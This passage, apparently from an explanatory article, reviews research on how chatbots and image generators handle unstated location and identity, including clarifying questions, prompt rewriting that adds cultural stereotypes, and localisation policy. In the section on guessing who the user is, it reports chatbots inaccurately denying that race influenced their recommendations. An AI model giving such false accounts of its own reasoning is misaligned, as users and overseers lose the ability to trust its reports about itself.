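The trained model's final answers also improved. Coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.67 on the vaguest requests and from 0.49 to 0.64 when only the goal was hidden. But it rose about as much on complete requests (from 0.58 to 0.74) as when only the goal was hidden, although the model hardly ever asked about complete requests. Some of the improvement on vague requests may therefore have come from something other than the information the model recovered, perhaps better use of what was already in the request.

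The trained Qwen's tendency to ask for clarification also transferred only partly to other tests. On AmbigQA, it asked about 16.3% of the questions with more than one valid answer, up from 1.1%. The deposit question is more like these than like a request to work on an article, so a model trained this way might still answer it without asking. VagueBench is also entirely in English, and its simulated user always cooperates. Real tenants may ignore the model's question, misunderstand it or refuse to reply.

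### When software rewrites the prompt

If a system rewrites the prompt, the user doesn't have to find the right wording or deal with a follow-up question. Some image generators from OpenAI and Google already do this, using a language model to translate or expand the prompt before they draw the picture. People who use the web versions can't see the new text and usually can't turn the feature off.

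*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) describes WORLDVIEW, a benchmark published in September. The researchers wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room". They used each one in English with no country, then in 31 pairings of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They gave the resulting 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5.

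The first measure, markedness, shows how far naming a place moves the rewritten prompt from the one with no place. If **e**₀ and **e**₁ are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the two rewritten prompts, then:

Markedness = 1 − cos(**e**₀, **e**₁)

The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa also scored high. Most places differed from the baseline in language as well as country, which may have raised their scores. But the British prompts were also in English, so language alone can't explain why the United States came closest to the default.

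A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Egypt should look different from one in Ohio. The second measure, flattening, comes closer to identifying a problem:

Flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. The software added words such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet" to between 77% and 96% of their prompts, including prompts about politics and advertising. For Egypt it added pyramids and hieroglyphs, and for Mexico it added sombreros and cactuses. The United States and Germany had some of the lowest scores. Flattening therefore affects some rich European countries at least as much as non-Western ones.

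Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting caused the stereotypes in the pictures. They gave the original prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, along with GPT-Image's rewritten versions, to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts. A vision model described the pictures, and the researchers measured flattening in the descriptions. With the rewritten prompts, average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for one image model and from 0.85 to 0.98 for the other. Kangaroos were typical of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones of the British ones, only when the prompts had been rewritten. For India, the image models added bindis and dhotis even with the original prompts, so the rewriting wasn't the only source of stereotypes.

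This is good evidence that software doing this work for users can add assumptions they didn't make. The full test covered only four English-speaking places, although a smaller one on Switzerland gave similar results. The users in this study had also named the country, so the software only added detail. Software that added "in Mexico" to the deposit question would be guessing the country, and a wrong guess would give the tenant the wrong law, a more serious error than an unwanted detail.

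A developer could instead add a standing instruction telling the model to infer the user's background before answering. In the CAPRI tests, this helped models choose the right units. It leaves the user's words unchanged, but the model still has to guess the user's background.

### Guessing who the user is

Names, dialect and interests can hint at a user's background, but acting on them can stereotype people. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) had seven chatbots recommend American universities and neighbourhoods in response to about 120,000 test requests. Some requests stated the user's race, some mentioned an organisation or activity associated with a racial group, and some used a dialect. The researchers then looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place.

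Stating a race affected the chatbots' recommendations most, and mentioning activities associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect. Dialect made little difference to which places they recommended. When the researchers asked afterwards whether race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots' denials were unreliable. GPT-4o recommended neighbourhoods that were on average 12.5% Black to users who gave no hint of their race, and 15.9% Black to Black users whom it told that race had played no part. So users can't find out what a chatbot assumed about them just by asking it.

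Ignoring identity has a drawback too. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get recommendations that reflected it. Kantharuban and colleagues therefore want chatbots to use identity when the user wishes, and to be open about it, rather than ignore it altogether. Their study covers only race in the United States, so it can't show how large the effect would be for nationality.

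In the deposit example, the chatbot can ask where the flat is without needing to know who the tenant is. Even an accurate "country" setting would lead it to answer some questions wrongly. A Mexican student in Madrid needs Spanish law for the deposit, may want Mexican recipes for dinner, and might need both countries' rules for a tax return. Someone who has moved from Madrid to Los Angeles may be asking about the flat in Madrid.

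It also requires less personal information. A chatbot could often estimate the country from an internet address or a billing address, but users may not know that it does so, and the estimate can be wrong if they are abroad or use software that masks their internet address. Some tenants, such as migrants without secure legal status, may have good reasons to keep their location private. For many legal questions, the chatbot needs only the country or state and doesn't need to store it. The tests with biographies also showed that some models can give worse answers when users disclose more about themselves.

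Developers could respond to these objections by making the assumption visible and easy to change. An answer could begin "This assumes the flat is in California", with a button to choose another place. The tenant would no longer have to work out from the deadline alone that the answer is for the wrong place, which is the hardest part of the prompting burden. Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location when it is missing, or stating the scope of the answer at the start. They leave it to later research to test whether such labels help people notice a mismatch.

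A visible label is less useful for remembered traits, which may affect many answers. When Kantharuban and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatGPT's memory was on unless users turned it off, and users had to look through it to learn what it had stored. Users would need to be able to correct or delete a trait and see when it had affected an answer.

### Changing the model itself

A model may have learned many countries' rules without learning which country each rule belongs to. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tried to fix this during pre-training by putting the web address, country and continent of origin before each news article. For comparison, they trained otherwise identical models without these labels. The models had 1 billion or 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

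The test used 1,700 questions whose answers differ between two countries, such as which agency publishes the census. A model passed if it preferred the right answer over the other country's answer in both cases. Every model in this comparison received the country with the question:

| Model size | Trained without labels (%) | Trained with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 3 billion | 21.4 | 24.1 |

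The labels helped a little, but the larger model did far better than the smaller one with or without them. When the prompt didn't include the country, the score was zero by design, because the two versions of the question were identical. This kind of training can help a model use a location, but the user or the software still has to supply it. Steering also requires someone to choose the country's vector, and it lowered accuracy on unrelated tests.

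### Stated policy and measured effect

In May 2025, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) described how far OpenAI would customise ChatGPT for different countries as one of the big open questions. OpenAI partly answered it in February 2026, when it published rules for localisation in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Localisation may change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response must indicate what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify any added information. OpenAI was testing a version for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum, but the announcement contains no results.

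These rules guard mainly against governments that might want a slanted chatbot. They don't settle which country's law the tenant should be told about, since answers about Spain and California can both be factually correct. It is also unclear whether the promise to identify added information covers words that software adds to an image prompt.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, addresses missing information more directly. It tells the model to consider where its assumptions about the user's goals matter and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its released models don't yet fully follow it. On VagueBench, GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions on at most 10.8% of vague requests. This low rate doesn't prove that the model breached the policy, because "as appropriate" leaves room for judgement,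 but it shows that a written policy is weak evidence of how a model will behave with users.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian life and culture in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The company worked with 261 Indian experts, who wrote the questions and listed what a good answer should include or avoid. Each item is worth points, and a model checks which items an answer meets. GPT-5 scored below 40%, according to the website Parameter.

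That score is low partly because of how OpenAI chose the questions. It kept only those that most of its strongest models had failed, including GPT-4o, o3 and, for some questions, GPT-5. This makes the test hard, but it also complicates OpenAI's claim that its models have improved significantly over time. Suppose two models each answer half of all questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a developer keeps only the questions that the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second 50%, although neither is better. OpenAI warns that the selection may distort comparisons between GPT-5 and other models, and that scores in different languages aren't comparable.

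IndQA also measures something different from localisation. A higher score could come from better reasoning, better Hindi or more knowledge of India, and the announcement doesn't compare questions that name India with questions that leave it out. A model could therefore improve on IndQA and still give American rules when someone in Mumbai asks in English about a deposit.
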